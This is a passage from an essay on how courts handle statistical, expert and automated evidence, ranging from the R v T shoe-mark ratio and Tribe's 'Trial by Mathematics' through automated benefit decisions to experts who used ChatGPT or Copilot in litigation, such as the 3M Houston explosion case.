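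Several attempts had come close. Britain's Forensic Science Service (FSS) began developing a model in the 1990s and produced a sales brochure, but the FSS closed and intellectual property problems kept the developers from selling the model themselves. Researchers in Lausanne gave theirs away to anyone who wrote to them, but only a sophisticated computer user could run it. A US military laboratory produced FRStat, which had a usable interface, and the laboratory's analysts testified about it in court. Critics later published technical objections to FRStat, and one interviewee worried that it might stop working after an Excel update.

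Many of the obstacles to the work were mundane. Governments hold millions of fingerprints but seldom share them with researchers, and NIST withdrew a small public collection after deciding that the donors hadn't given proper consent. One researcher has suggested using koala prints instead. The companies that sell fingerprint search systems seemed the obvious candidates to build a model into their products, but their customers weren't asking for one.

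Interviewees described examiners who lacked training in statistics and dreaded having to explain a number they didn't understand. No laboratory wanted to lose the first case. Another interviewee said that examiners mistrust algorithms whose workings they can't see, and that "they are accustomed to make this evaluation themselves".

Interviews with twenty-one sympathetic people can't show how common these worries are among examiners. But the interviews do weaken one argument for experience, that examiners would have switched to statistics by now if statistics were any better, since examiners can't switch to a product that nobody sells or supports. Their fear of testifying is also partly reasonable, because an expert who can't explain a figure can't defend it. Cole and Sola note that where no tool exists, an examiner who accepts that rarity must be stated can only make up a figure from training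 and experience.

### How a footwear examiner reached 100

*R v T* was a 2010 English appeal about shoe mark evidence. A jury had convicted T of murder, partly because marks at the scene resembled a pair of Nike trainers that police found in his house after his arrest. Mr Ryder, an examiner from the Forensic Science Service, testified that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that the trainers had made the marks. He did not tell the jury that he had calculated a likelihood ratio.

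The law professor David Kaye reconstructs Ryder's calculation in *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It* (2012). Ryder assumed that if T's trainers had made the marks, it was practically certain the marks would look as they did. He then estimated, for each of four features, how many other shoes would match the marks.

| Feature | Other shoes that would agree | Contribution to the ratio |
|---|---|---|
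| Sole pattern | 20% | 5 |
| Size | 10% | 10 |
| Wear | 50% | 2 |
| Damage | about 100% | 1 |

Multiplying the last column gives 5 × 10 × 2 × 1 = 100. This is valid only if the features are independent, or if each percentage is a share of the shoes that already match on the features above it. Ryder seems to have used the second kind of percentage for wear. The statistician James Curran, in StatsChat's *The use of Bayes' Theorem in jeopardy in the United Kingdom?* (2011), understood the 50% as a share of the trainers with that pattern and roughly that size.

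Only the figure for sole pattern came straight from a database. Another source showed that 3% of the shoes sold with that pattern were size 11, T's size, but Ryder couldn't be sure of the exact size of the shoe that left the marks, so he raised the figure to 10%. If he had used 3%, the ratio would have been about 333. The 50% for wear was his own estimate. He gave the damage no weight because he thought it ruled out hardly any shoes beyond those the other features had already ruled out.

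The FSS had a standard scale for turning ratios into words, and anything from 10 to 100 counted as "moderate support". Ryder's result was at the top of that band. A slightly higher one would have been "moderately strong support", so his caution about the size changed the words the jury heard.

His choice of database mattered far more. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, report that the 20% came from shoes that FSS laboratories had examined between 2005 and 2007. Curran describes the same database as a collection of marks from crime scenes. But under cross-examination, Ryder gave national figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole between 1996 and 2006, while shops in the United Kingdom had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years.

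Dividing those figures gives a frequency of about 0.26% for the pattern among sports shoes, which raises its contribution to the ratio from 5 to about 380. With Ryder's other estimates unchanged, the total would be about 7,600 instead of 100. The calculation is crude, because the two periods differ and the records left out counterfeits and sales through the Foot Locker chain. Still, the higher total would have moved the evidence up two bands on the FSS scale, to "strong support".

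The smaller figure is probably closer to the truth. As Redmayne and colleagues point out, middle-aged university lecturers presumably don't buy the same trainers as teenage schoolboys, and the shoes that most often leave marks at crime scenes aren't the most popular with the public. The FSS figures came from people who, like T, had been police suspects. This is the strongest part of the case for local context, because an examiner with only the national figures would have overstated the evidence against T many times over. However, a database of local casework corrected the figure, so nobody had to rely on an examiner's memory.

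### Why the court preferred experience

The Court of Appeal quashed T's conviction. The judges worried that the jury had heard the national figures, which made the trainers seem rarer than they were in the data Ryder had used to reach his conclusion. They also held that an expert must explain in the report how he reached his conclusion, and Ryder had not mentioned his calculation in any of his three reports.

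The formula came to light because Allan Jamieson, a defence expert, went through the laboratory's working papers after the trial and found it next to the words "mod evidence". The judges remarked that he had no expertise in footwear marks. In *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011), from his own organisation, The Forensic Institute, he maintains that he didn't need any because he was assessing whether the method had a scientific basis. He says he would have felt equally comfortable doing the same for astrology.

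The judges went beyond the question of disclosure and ruled that footwear examiners should not use a formula at all, because the data were too weak. The FSS database covered 8,122 shoes, while people in Britain bought about 42 million pairs of sports shoes a year. Fashion, counterfeiting, local availability and how long people keep their shoes all affect how common a pattern is, and nobody had measured those effects. Examiners outside the FSS could see the database only when reviewing an FSS report.

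An examiner could still say that a shoe "could have made" the mark. If the size or pattern was unusual, for example, he could also give an opinion on how strong the evidence was, as long as he made clear that it was subjective and based on his experience. He should avoid the word "scientific", because jurors might think it implied more precision than the field could offer.

Ryder's account made this ruling easier. He said he had done the calculation "to confirm an opinion substantially based on his experience" and to express it in standard terms. Some of his FSS colleagues hardly used the databases. If his opinion rested mostly on experience, the judges had some reason to want the jury told so. Their worry about false precision was also sound, because a different choice of data could multiply the result by 76.

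### The statisticians' reply

Many forensic scientists and statisticians thought the judges had drawn the wrong lesson. Charles Berger, John Buckleton and colleagues restated the principles of interpreting evidence in *Evidence evaluation* (2011) and warned that some passages of the judgment could harm forensic science. The critics were not wholly independent of one another, since Graham Jackson, for example, co-wrote both this reply and the article by Redmayne and colleagues.

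Their central point is that an expert who drops the formula still has to make the judgement. An examiner who says from experience that a shoe match is fairly strong evidence must have some idea of how many other shoes would match. Ryder wrote that idea down as four percentages, and Jamieson could criticise the calculation only because Ryder had left it in the file. Anyone who disagreed could say that 10% was too high for the size, or that half was a guess, and work out what difference it made.

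Redmayne and colleagues say that a doctor who relies on never having seen a particular kind of case in forty years of practice is also using data, stored in memory instead of a database. They don't claim the database is always better. But without numbers, a cautious expert's "moderate support" may mean the same as a bolder colleague's "very strong support", and the jury has no way to tell.

They were harsher about the phrase "could have made". Millions of other shoes could also have made the mark, and jurors may assume that the prosecution would not mention the match unless it meant something. In the case of Barry George, convicted of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando, prosecutors relied on a particle of firearm residue in his pocket. It later emerged that the particle was just as likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so the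 particle was worthless as evidence, yet an expert could truthfully have said that it "could have come" from the shooting.

A sample of 8,122 shoes may be enough, since opinion polls make useful predictions about tens of millions of voters from about a thousand well-chosen people. The sample must suit the question and support a conclusion of the strength claimed, and Ryder had claimed only moderate support. This argument answers the complaint about the size of the database better than the complaint about the other estimates, because the 50% figure for wear was not based on any sample.

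Geoffrey Morrison, one of the researchers who tested the voice-comparison program, argues in *The likelihood-ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* (2012) that a likelihood ratio is a way of reasoning, which an expert can use without a database or a statistical model. But he strongly prefers measurements and representative data, and wants researchers to test the whole method under conditions like those of the case. On this view, an examiner who uses the formula makes their guesses explicit, but only testing can show whether those guesses are good.

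Jamieson's Forensic Institute reads the judgment more narrowly than the critics feared. It argues that the judges rejected the ratio only where reliable data were missing, and cites their remark that courts would have to consider how to use and explain the ratio if such data existed.

### What experienced opinion looked like afterwards

The following March, in *R v South* (2011), the Court of Appeal applied the ruling. A burglar had smashed the glass in the front door of a student house in Bournemouth and stepped on envelopes inside. The examiner, Michael Jones, had worked in the field since 1982. He found that the marks agreed with Sergio South's trainers in pattern, size and wear, and said this gave "moderately strong support" for the view that the trainers had made them. He had seen that type of shoe in only 2% of his cases.

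The judges saw nothing wrong with this, because Jones had relied on his experience. They dismissed the appeal, though there was also other evidence, as police had found an iPod stolen from the house among South's possessions. But an examiner's past cases are also a casework database, and a frequency of 2% in them implies a ratio of about 50 for the type of shoe alone. The judgment does not record how many cases Jones had in mind or when he had seen them, so a rival expert would have had less to check than in *R v T*.

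Jones also took his wording from a scale based on probability. South's barrister told the Court of Appeal that Jones had said in cross-examination that the phrase meant a probability of considerably more than 50% that the shoes had made the mark. If so, he had confused the strength of the evidence with the probability that South's shoes were the source. The judges did not comment on the difference. Kaye concludes in *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) that English courts would now accept even a probability that a particular shoe made a mark, as long as it was a personal judgement and not drawn from systematic data.

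Forensic scientists' own guidance, by contrast, uses the likelihood ratio. The 2015 European guideline that Champod and colleagues explain is built on it. In 2021 the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, whose office had supported the ratio before the judges in *R v T*, also issued guidance that uses it. An examiner in Jones's position could still rely on his 2%, but he would have to put it in the report, explain where it came from and show how it led to his conclusion.

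## The case for reasons from an accountable person

An examiner who writes down where his 2% figure came from gives the other side something to challenge. Many legal scholars think being able to challenge the figure matters even when it is right. They want an accountable person to give reasons that explain why a conclusion follows from the facts of the case, and that the affected person can test and dispute. Their opponents reply that most people in a dispute want a correct answer soon, and that the reasons officials give are often poor.

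In *The Probity/Policy Distinction in the Statistical Evidence Debate*, Jonathan Koehler complains that critics of statistics in court often confuse two objections: that numbers lead courts to wrong answers, and that courts have good reason to refuse certain numbers even if they would make verdicts more accurate. Experiments can test the first objection, but someone who makes the second, on grounds of policy, can accept everything Meehl found.

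### Tribe on numbers in the courtroom

The modern debate grew out of a misuse of probability in a Los Angeles robbery trial. Witnesses had described a white woman with a blond ponytail and a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache, and police arrested a couple who roughly fitted the description. At the trial, a mathematics instructor testified that one multiplies the probabilities of independent events to find the chance of them all occurring. The prosecutor supplied the probabilities himself, including one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in a thousand for an interracial couple, and the product was one in 12 million.

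In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court overturned the resulting conviction. Nobody had offered any evidence for the probabilities, and the features weren't independent, since bearded men often have moustaches. The witnesses might also have been wrong. As with the shoe mark in the flowerbed, even a correct figure would not have been the chance that the defendants were innocent, because among 24 million possible couples, about two would fit the description.

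Laurence Tribe had drafted much of that opinion as a law clerk. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), he argued that even competent mathematics usually does more harm than good when jurors use it to decide the facts. He was answering Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who wanted to show jurors how to combine a statistic with the other evidence. In their example, someone has stabbed a woman, and a palm print on the knife resembles her boyfriend's. One person in a thousand has such a print. If the other evidence gives a 25% chance that the boyfriend used the knife to kill her, the print raises that chance to 99.7%.

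Tribe noticed that this calculation allows for only two explanations, guilt and coincidence. The killer could have worn gloves and planted the boyfriend's own knife. The boyfriend, if guilty, could also have worn gloves or wiped the handle. Let $p$ be the earlier probability of 25%, $f$ the frequency of the print, $F$ the chance that someone framed him, and $g$ the chance that he would have left no matching print if he had done it. Then the probability that he did it is approximately

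$$\frac{(1-g)\,p}{(1-g)\,p + (f+F)(1-p)}$$

If $g$ and $F$ are both 10%, the answer drops from 99.7% to about 75%. Tribe suspected that a lawyer and a statistician had missed the possibility of a frame-up because it was hard to fit into their formula. He called this the dwarfing of soft variables, and thought jurors would be at least as prone to it. A trial with some numerical evidence might then produce more mistakes than a trial with none.

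A calculation exposed the error, though, as Tribe himself acknowledged. He objected to using such formulas in front of a jury. The European guideline on likelihood ratios avoids part of the problem by leaving the probability of guilt to the court.

There is little evidence that numbers overwhelm jurors. Thompson and Schumann (1987) found that legal writers disagreed about whether jurors would give statistical evidence too much weight or too little. In *Statistics in the Jury Box*, people summoned for jury duty watched a videotaped mock trial in which an expert testified that mitochondrial DNA evidence excluded 99.98% of the population. Some jurors fell for well-known fallacies, but the figure did not overwhelm them as a group, and errors that helped the defence were more common than errors that helped the prosecution.

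Tribe's policy objections don't depend on jurors making mistakes. Suppose a juror calculates a 95% chance of guilt and votes to convict. She has then told the defendant that she accepts a one-in-twenty risk of punishing an innocent man. Tribe knew that courts convict innocent people anyway, but he saw a moral difference between an error that a jury tried to avoid and a risk that it measured and accepted. He also thought that asking jurors to estimate guilt early in a trial would undermine the presumption of innocence, which he considered a public sign that the accused still deserves respect. He regarded a trial as partly a search for the truth and partly a ritual that expresses such commitments.

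But leaving the doubt unstated does not reduce it. If one in twenty of the people a court convicts is innocent, silence protects the court's reputation without helping the innocent. Tribe conceded that acknowledging the doubt could create pressure for reform. His argument is persuasive against asking jurors to calculate the probability of guilt, but much less so against letting an expert state how strong a single shoe mark is as evidence. He was even inclined to let defendants introduce figures to rebut an expert who says that a trace "almost certainly" came from them.

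### Rules hidden in code

Most people who lose something because of an automated decision never have their case heard by a jury. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes Colorado's automated public benefits system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied public health insurance to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law, and the state took two years to remove it. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Staff entered fictitious data to get around its faults, and the official instructions for doing so ran to 5,943 pages.

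Citron's legal argument starts from two ways in which American agencies exercise power. An agency can make a general rule, usually after inviting public comment, or decide an individual case, after telling the person why and offering a hearing. A programmer who mistranslates a rule both makes a new rule and decides cases by it, without either set of safeguards. The public cannot comment on the new rule because nobody knows it exists. The person it harms can ask for a hearing, but Colorado's system kept no record of which rules it had applied, so a woman with cancer could not find out that she had been refused because of an income limit that was not in the actual rules.

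In Colorado, caseworkers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but vast numbers of mistakes still went uncorrected. Citron blames this partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over other evidence. She would require agencies to keep an audit trail of every fact and rule behind a decision and to publish the source code, and would make hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on the computer. She would not automate decisions that the law leaves to judgement, such as whether someone has extenuating circumstances.

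A defender of automation could point out that Citron was able to count the incorrect rules because the programmers recorded their corrections in release notes, while no comparable list exists of the rules that caseworkers misremember. Correcting a program also fixes the error in every office at once. Citron prefers well-built automation where consistency matters more than discretion. But agencies have to pay for the repairs, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that underfunded agencies turned to automation largely to contain costs. An agency that automates to save money has little incentive to hire people to look for its mistakes.

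### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by a standard method that comes from a dispute about disability benefits. In 1972 officials reviewed George Eldridge's answers to a questionnaire and some medical reports, decided that he was no longer disabled, and stopped his payments. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, and a decision typically took more than a year. He argued that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing first.

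The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed:

- the importance of what the person stands to lose;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

Expert evidence was central to the result. The majority thought an oral hearing would add little because most such cases turn on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports by physician specialists". They were less sure how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions one counted. In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home and furniture and was sleeping in one bed with his wife and children.

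In its simplest form, the test favours a safeguard when

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of a wrongful decision, $L$ is the harm that such a decision does, and $C$ is the cost of the safeguard in each case.

Suppose that an agency's program stops people's benefits, and that 8% of the stops are wrong. A prior hearing would cost $600 and catch half of the mistakes, cutting the error rate by four percentage points. If a wrongful stop does $5,000 of harm before an appeal corrects it, each hearing prevents an average of 0.04 × $5,000 = $200 of harm, which is less than it costs, so the agency can refuse to hold it. If people who wrongly lose benefits tend to be evicted, and the harm is really $20,000, each hearing prevents $800 of harm and the agency should hold it. The result depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does, which nobody has measured.

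Citron found that the test can undervalue a procedure when courts ignore its benefit to future claimants, a flaw that matters particularly for software. Suppose a claimant wants an expert to examine the program's code for $150,000, with a 50% chance of finding a fault that causes 300 of the 800 wrongful stops each year. If the court counts only this claimant, the expected benefit is at most 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500, far less than the examination would cost. If it counts everyone the fault affects, the expected benefit is $750,000 in the first year alone. Once the program is corrected, using it again costs almost nothing, whereas each new hearing costs about the same as the last. Citron therefore wants courts to count future cases.

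Cary Coglianese, another law professor, thinks automation can easily pass the test. He and David Lehr argued in 2017 that machine learning can reduce errors and costs without changing the person's interest. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese goes further and says that responsible use of these programs could serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice does. Colorado's system does not count as responsible use. The argument also needs evidence that the program is more accurate at the decision in question, which is hard to get for disability claims.

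### What the balance leaves out

Suppose instead that a program and an official cost the same and each make mistakes in 4% of cases. The official listens to the claimant and explains the decision, while the program only issues a result. The two are equal under the *Mathews* test, yet most people would prefer the official.

Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because it lets the affected person present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favour. Jeremy Waldron argues that hearings treat people as having their own point of view on how a rule applies to them. In the year *Mathews* was decided, Jerry Mashaw made a related complaint that the Court had considered accuracy and cost but neglected dignity and equality.

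Tribe had already objected to the kind of formula an economist might suggest here, in which respect is given a price and added to $L$. He thought that a community's choice of procedures partly determines what it values, so a formula that takes those values as given misses what is at stake. But hearings also use money that could go to benefits. In the example above, hearings for all 10,000 people would cost $6 million a year, enough to pay 500 people's benefits for that year. A claimant who goes without income so that others can have a hearing also has a complaint about respect.

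Frank Pasquale, writing in 2019, put the emphasis on being understood. He argued that due process depends on one person giving another an account that she can follow as a story, and that legal software has done well mainly where the facts and the law are both clear, as with a simple tax return. Elsewhere someone has to interpret the law and answer for the interpretation. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), he opposed letting agencies and companies use contracts to move people into automated adjudication. This is a reasonable worry about people who need the money and will sign anything. His ideal is a demanding one for human institutions as well, since plenty of officials send form letters that nobody can follow. (Whether a program could write adequate reasons itself is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

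### Mercy and machine witnesses

Criminal courts were replacing human judgement long before they had neural networks. *Trial by Machine* (Roth, 2016) places forensic software in the same trend as sentencing formulas and mechanical stand-ins for guilt. A fixed blood-alcohol limit, for instance, spares a jury from deciding whether a driver was fit to drive. Andrea Roth, a law professor, accepts that mechanisation could make justice more objective. But she objects that it has developed unevenly, often in ways that help prosecutors, and that it removes chances for a person to show mercy or recognise that a rule doesn't fit the case.

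In *Automatic*, a review of her article, Zarsky (2016) was not persuaded that automation is worse than the alternatives, but agreed that its weaknesses need to be found and fixed. Mercy also introduces noise, because whether a defendant receives it depends partly on which judge hears the case.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth considers machines whose output a jury has to take on trust. A human witness may lie, misperceive or speak ambiguously, and cross-examination can reveal this. A machine can mislead a jury in comparable ways if its designers build in a false result, make a mistake in the code or leave its output unclear, but a lawyer can't cross-examine it. Roth would give the other side different ways to check the machine, such as access to the program before trial and records of its earlier results. A New Jersey case, *State v. Chun* (2008), suggests that this works. Experts examined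 the code of a breath tester and found a fault that could produce a wrong reading if a driver gave a third sample. The state's highest court still accepted the machine as generally reliable, but required a correction.

Testing of this kind makes a machine's evidence more trustworthy, but it doesn't provide anyone who can show mercy. In 2019, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman contrasted equitable justice, in which a judge reflects on how general principles apply to a particular person, with codified justice, which applies standard procedures to a set of facts. They predicted that AI would push courts towards codified justice, because machines do it well, and that legislators would then rewrite the law to suit the machines. Something similar had already happened on a small scale. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts, where technology staff talked officials out of benefits policies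 that would have been expensive to automate.

Recent experiments support the first half of the prediction. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. How sympathetic the defendant seemed had swayed the judges, while precedent had hardly affected them. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and prompting it to behave more like a judge made no difference. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a case about a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time.

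These results are hard to count as a loss. A war criminal's pleasant manner is a poor reason to reverse a conviction, and the parties to a car accident are entitled to the law as written. Re and Solow-Niederman's concern is stronger where the law requires individual judgement, such as when a judge must decide how much a defendant's hardship should reduce a sentence.

### Judgement by someone who could be judged

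In 2019, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. They called this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts today knows that they could be a defendant next year. The argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine, because a program cannot be put on trial or lose its liberty. A review in the online journal JOTWELL quotes their view that "jurors respond to the act of judgment as humans, not as officials", which they thought valuable even if a professional judge would have reached the same verdict.

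The argument fits juries better than it fits most of the people who decide cases. A well-paid judge runs little risk of needing welfare benefits, and the programmers and legislators behind an automated system are as subject to the law as any juror. The argument also has little bearing on much expert evidence. A court needs a footwear examiner who can tell how many other shoes would leave the same mark, and the examiner's own risk of being accused of a crime is irrelevant to that. Role-reversibility matters more when the decision is about blame or what a community owes someone. A disability assessment lies somewhere in between, because it mixes medical facts with a view of what work it is fair to expect.

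### Awful humans

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi respond to the argument that the failings of human judges are a reason to use machines. They accept that human decisions are often bad, but argue that machines make a different kind of decision because they give more weight to quantifiable information and cannot choose between conflicting values.

Sentencing is their main example. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, and he objected that the judge had relied on COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending and whose workings are a trade secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, reasoning that the score only gave the judge more complete information. Solove and Matsumi reply that a judge can't work out from the score how much the risk of reoffending should count towards punishment, and that a precise figure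 distracts from that decision. They also doubt that such predictions have a fixed right answer, since prison itself affects whether someone reoffends.

They even find some value in inconsistency, because a bias that applies only sometimes does less harm than one that applies every time. This is plausible in hiring, where an applicant rejected by one biased employer can try another, unless all the employers use the same program. It is less convincing in court, where a defendant normally can't try another judge.

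The law professor Aziz Huq is more sceptical about human decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he looked for a general justification for such a right and found none after considering accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to other people. He noted that judges' discretion has itself had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In a calibrated system, about 30% of the people rated at a 30% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend.

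Huq and his opponents agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Solove and Matsumi point out that he, too, thinks machines are not yet suitable for decisions with an ethical component. Calibration would protect Loomis from a bad prediction, but someone would still have to decide what the prediction justified.

European law gives people a limited right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machine. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice clarified what explanation they can demand. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, which would give her reasons she could dispute, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

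Waiting for a human decision can also be unjust. The US Government Accountability Office found that almost 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their disability appeals. Many would have lost, and a program that quickly but wrongly refused them would have been no better. But a right to a hearing does little for someone who dies before it takes place, and scholars who defend hearings seldom say which other claimants should wait longer so that these hearings can be held.

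### Do people find machine decisions less fair?

People are more inclined to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair, so public opinion matters in practice, even though it can't settle whether a procedure respects people. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who, depending on the version, was refused a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that a highly competent human had decided the case, and others that a highly competent algorithm had.

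People rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second study, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. Giving John a hearing raised the ratings in that study by 0.29 points, and making the decision easy to follow raised them by 0.30. Neither effect clearly differed between the human and the algorithm. Together, the two improvements roughly equal the gap, so an algorithm that offered both would score about the same as a human who offered neither.

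That comparison gives the machine an advantage, because a human judge who holds a hearing and explains the decision would still be ahead. But it is realistic for many benefit claims, where the human alternative is often an official reading a file, as in Eldridge's case. When Chen and colleagues explored why people preferred the human, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than any sense that a human would listen or understand. If so, people might come to accept machines with a good public record, and the public cares less about participation than the philosophers who stress it suppose.

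These ratings call for caution because the participants were reading about a stranger's case and might feel differently about losing their own liberty or income. Ratings also can't show whether a hearing could change the result, so an agency could improve its scores by letting claimants talk to a computer, even if it ignored what they said.

Other studies suggest that people care about which part of the work a machine does. Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel (2024) found that people thought it fairer to use algorithms for gathering information than for the later stages of a court's decision. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach (2023) asked people about the fairness of decisions in policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People rated fully automated decisions the least fair. They gave the highest ratings to decisions in which a machine made a prediction and a person stayed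 closely involved, rating these above decisions left entirely to humans.

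## The case for a named expert who uses the machine and answers for it

Rule-makers have mostly settled on a compromise that lets an expert use software, including a chatbot, as long as a named person adopts the opinion and answers questions about it in court.

Under this compromise, a well-tested program can add consistency and accuracy, while the expert can still notice, for example, that a local shop has just sold off the shoe in question. The other side can also question the expert. The arrangement needs little new law, because English experts already owe the court an independent opinion, and Rule 702 already requires American parties to show that their experts' methods are reliable. But it works only if the expert can tell when the machine is wrong and the court can tell whose opinion it is hearing.

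### The Houston report

In January 2020, gas from a disconnected hose built up inside Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, and exploded when an employee turned on the lights, killing three people. The victims sued 3M, among others, because it serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M blamed Watson Grinding and hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer at Knighthawk Engineering, to say whether 3M's technician had serviced the detectors with proper care. Knighthawk billed about $90,000 for his 30-page report, according to Racket's *3M Paid Expert Witness $475/Hour to Use ChatGPT to Defend Company* (2026).

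Court records obtained by Koebler (2026) for *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* include the instructions Autenrieth typed into ChatGPT. He asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M, which should "show how 3M is 0% at fault". According to Irish Legal News' *US*, he also wanted the report to show why his background suited him to give the opinion. In another chat, he uploaded a picture of a gas detector and asked what he was looking at.

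*AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026) reports that the draft came back seventeen minutes later. It first described the engineer's task as evaluating whether 3M had met the standard of care. It then acknowledged that dividing legal fault was a matter for the court, but gave 3M "0% technical causative responsibility". Someone who read only the report could not have known what its author had asked for.

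The instructions came to light because one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked chatbot-written. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* describes what followed. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition, the questioning under oath before trial, for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. 3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand instead. He admitted that ChatGPT had written most of the report but stood by his credentials.

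In August 2026 the jury awarded the 24 plaintiffs $61.5 million and found 3M 30% responsible. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. Other juries had already disagreed widely about the same explosion. *Jury Awards $118M for Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion* (Shrake, 2025) reports that one put 3M's share at 49% in November 2025, and *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reports that another blamed Watson Grinding alone in May 2026. The 30% figure falls between those results, so it is weak evidence of how much the report or the chat logs hurt 3M.

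Supporters of the compromise can fairly count Houston as a success. The report had a named author, and the plaintiffs could demand his working papers and question him about them. Hired experts were shading their opinions long before ChatGPT, but they seldom left a written record of it. Swift argues that chatbot users leave one because a chatbot can't take a hint, so they have to spell out what a human assistant would have understood from their tone of voice.

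He doubts that this will last. Experts who know that opponents may read their prompts can avoid the company account, or ask for several versions and keep the one they like. Suppose that a chatbot, asked neutrally whether the technician took proper care, answers in 3M's favour 30% of the time. If the answers are independent, an expert who asks five times has a chance of

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

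of getting at least one favourable draft, and every prompt in the log will look innocent. Opponents would notice only if the expert had kept the other four drafts.

Opponents may not get to see an expert's chat logs. Texas lets opponents obtain material that a testifying expert prepares for a case, but US federal rules have protected drafts of expert reports since 2010, and an expert could argue that a long chat is a series of drafts. Swift reports that at least one American court has held that an expert's prompts are part of the method and open to the other side, though that ruling is under challenge. The parties' own prompts are a separate matter. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a ruling that protected a plaintiff's chats with ChatGPT but made the plaintiff disclose which case documents it had uploaded. The Texas court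 rejected the reasoning of a federal court in New York.

American lawyers have long helped to draft their experts' reports, and most courts seem to let the other side question the expert about that help. JD Supra's *New Question for Expert Witness* asks whether help from a chatbot should be treated the same way. An expert who writes the prompts and reviews the answers has arguably still prepared the report, but nobody can reliably follow a chatbot's reasoning. The comparison with lawyers seems fair when the expert already has an opinion and only wants help putting it into words. In Houston, the plaintiffs' lawyer Will Moye told Koebler that Autenrieth had relied on ChatGPT to form his opinions as well as to write them down. If so, the plaintiffs were questioning Autenrieth about conclusions he had not reached himself.

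### Checks, citations and drafts

Other courts have dealt with milder uses. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) write in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* that the consequences range from a mild admonishment to the complete exclusion of the expert's opinions.

In a New York product liability case about an axe, the expert finished his report and then asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to its handle. The answer matched his opinion. The defendant tried to have his evidence excluded, but the federal judge saw "little risk" that the query had impaired his judgement, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. The expert had based his opinion on decades of work in manufacturing and engineering, and it would have been the same without the chatbot.

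The expert in *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute decided in 2024, had also used a chatbot only to check his work, but he did much worse. He couldn't remember what he had typed into Microsoft's Copilot or explain what sources it had used. The judge tried a similar question on three court computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. The gap is small, but a calculation of what an investment would have earned should give the same result each time. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the court told lawyers to disclose such use and to expect a *Frye* hearing on general acceptance before a court admits AI-generated evidence.

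The two rulings may differ because the engineer's opinion held up better without the chatbot. He could defend his view of the axe from experience. The expert in *Weber* had left fund fees and taxes out of his testimony, so the judge had more reason to question the value of the supposed check. The rulings are hard to reconcile based only on whether each expert formed his opinion before opening the chatbot.

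In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Stanford researcher Jeff Hancock knew his subject but failed to check his sources. His expert declaration supporting Minnesota's law on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) cited articles that did not exist. Hancock said he had left himself notes to add citations, and the chatbot had apparently treated them as requests to supply some. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court", according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025). She did not fault him for using AI in his research.

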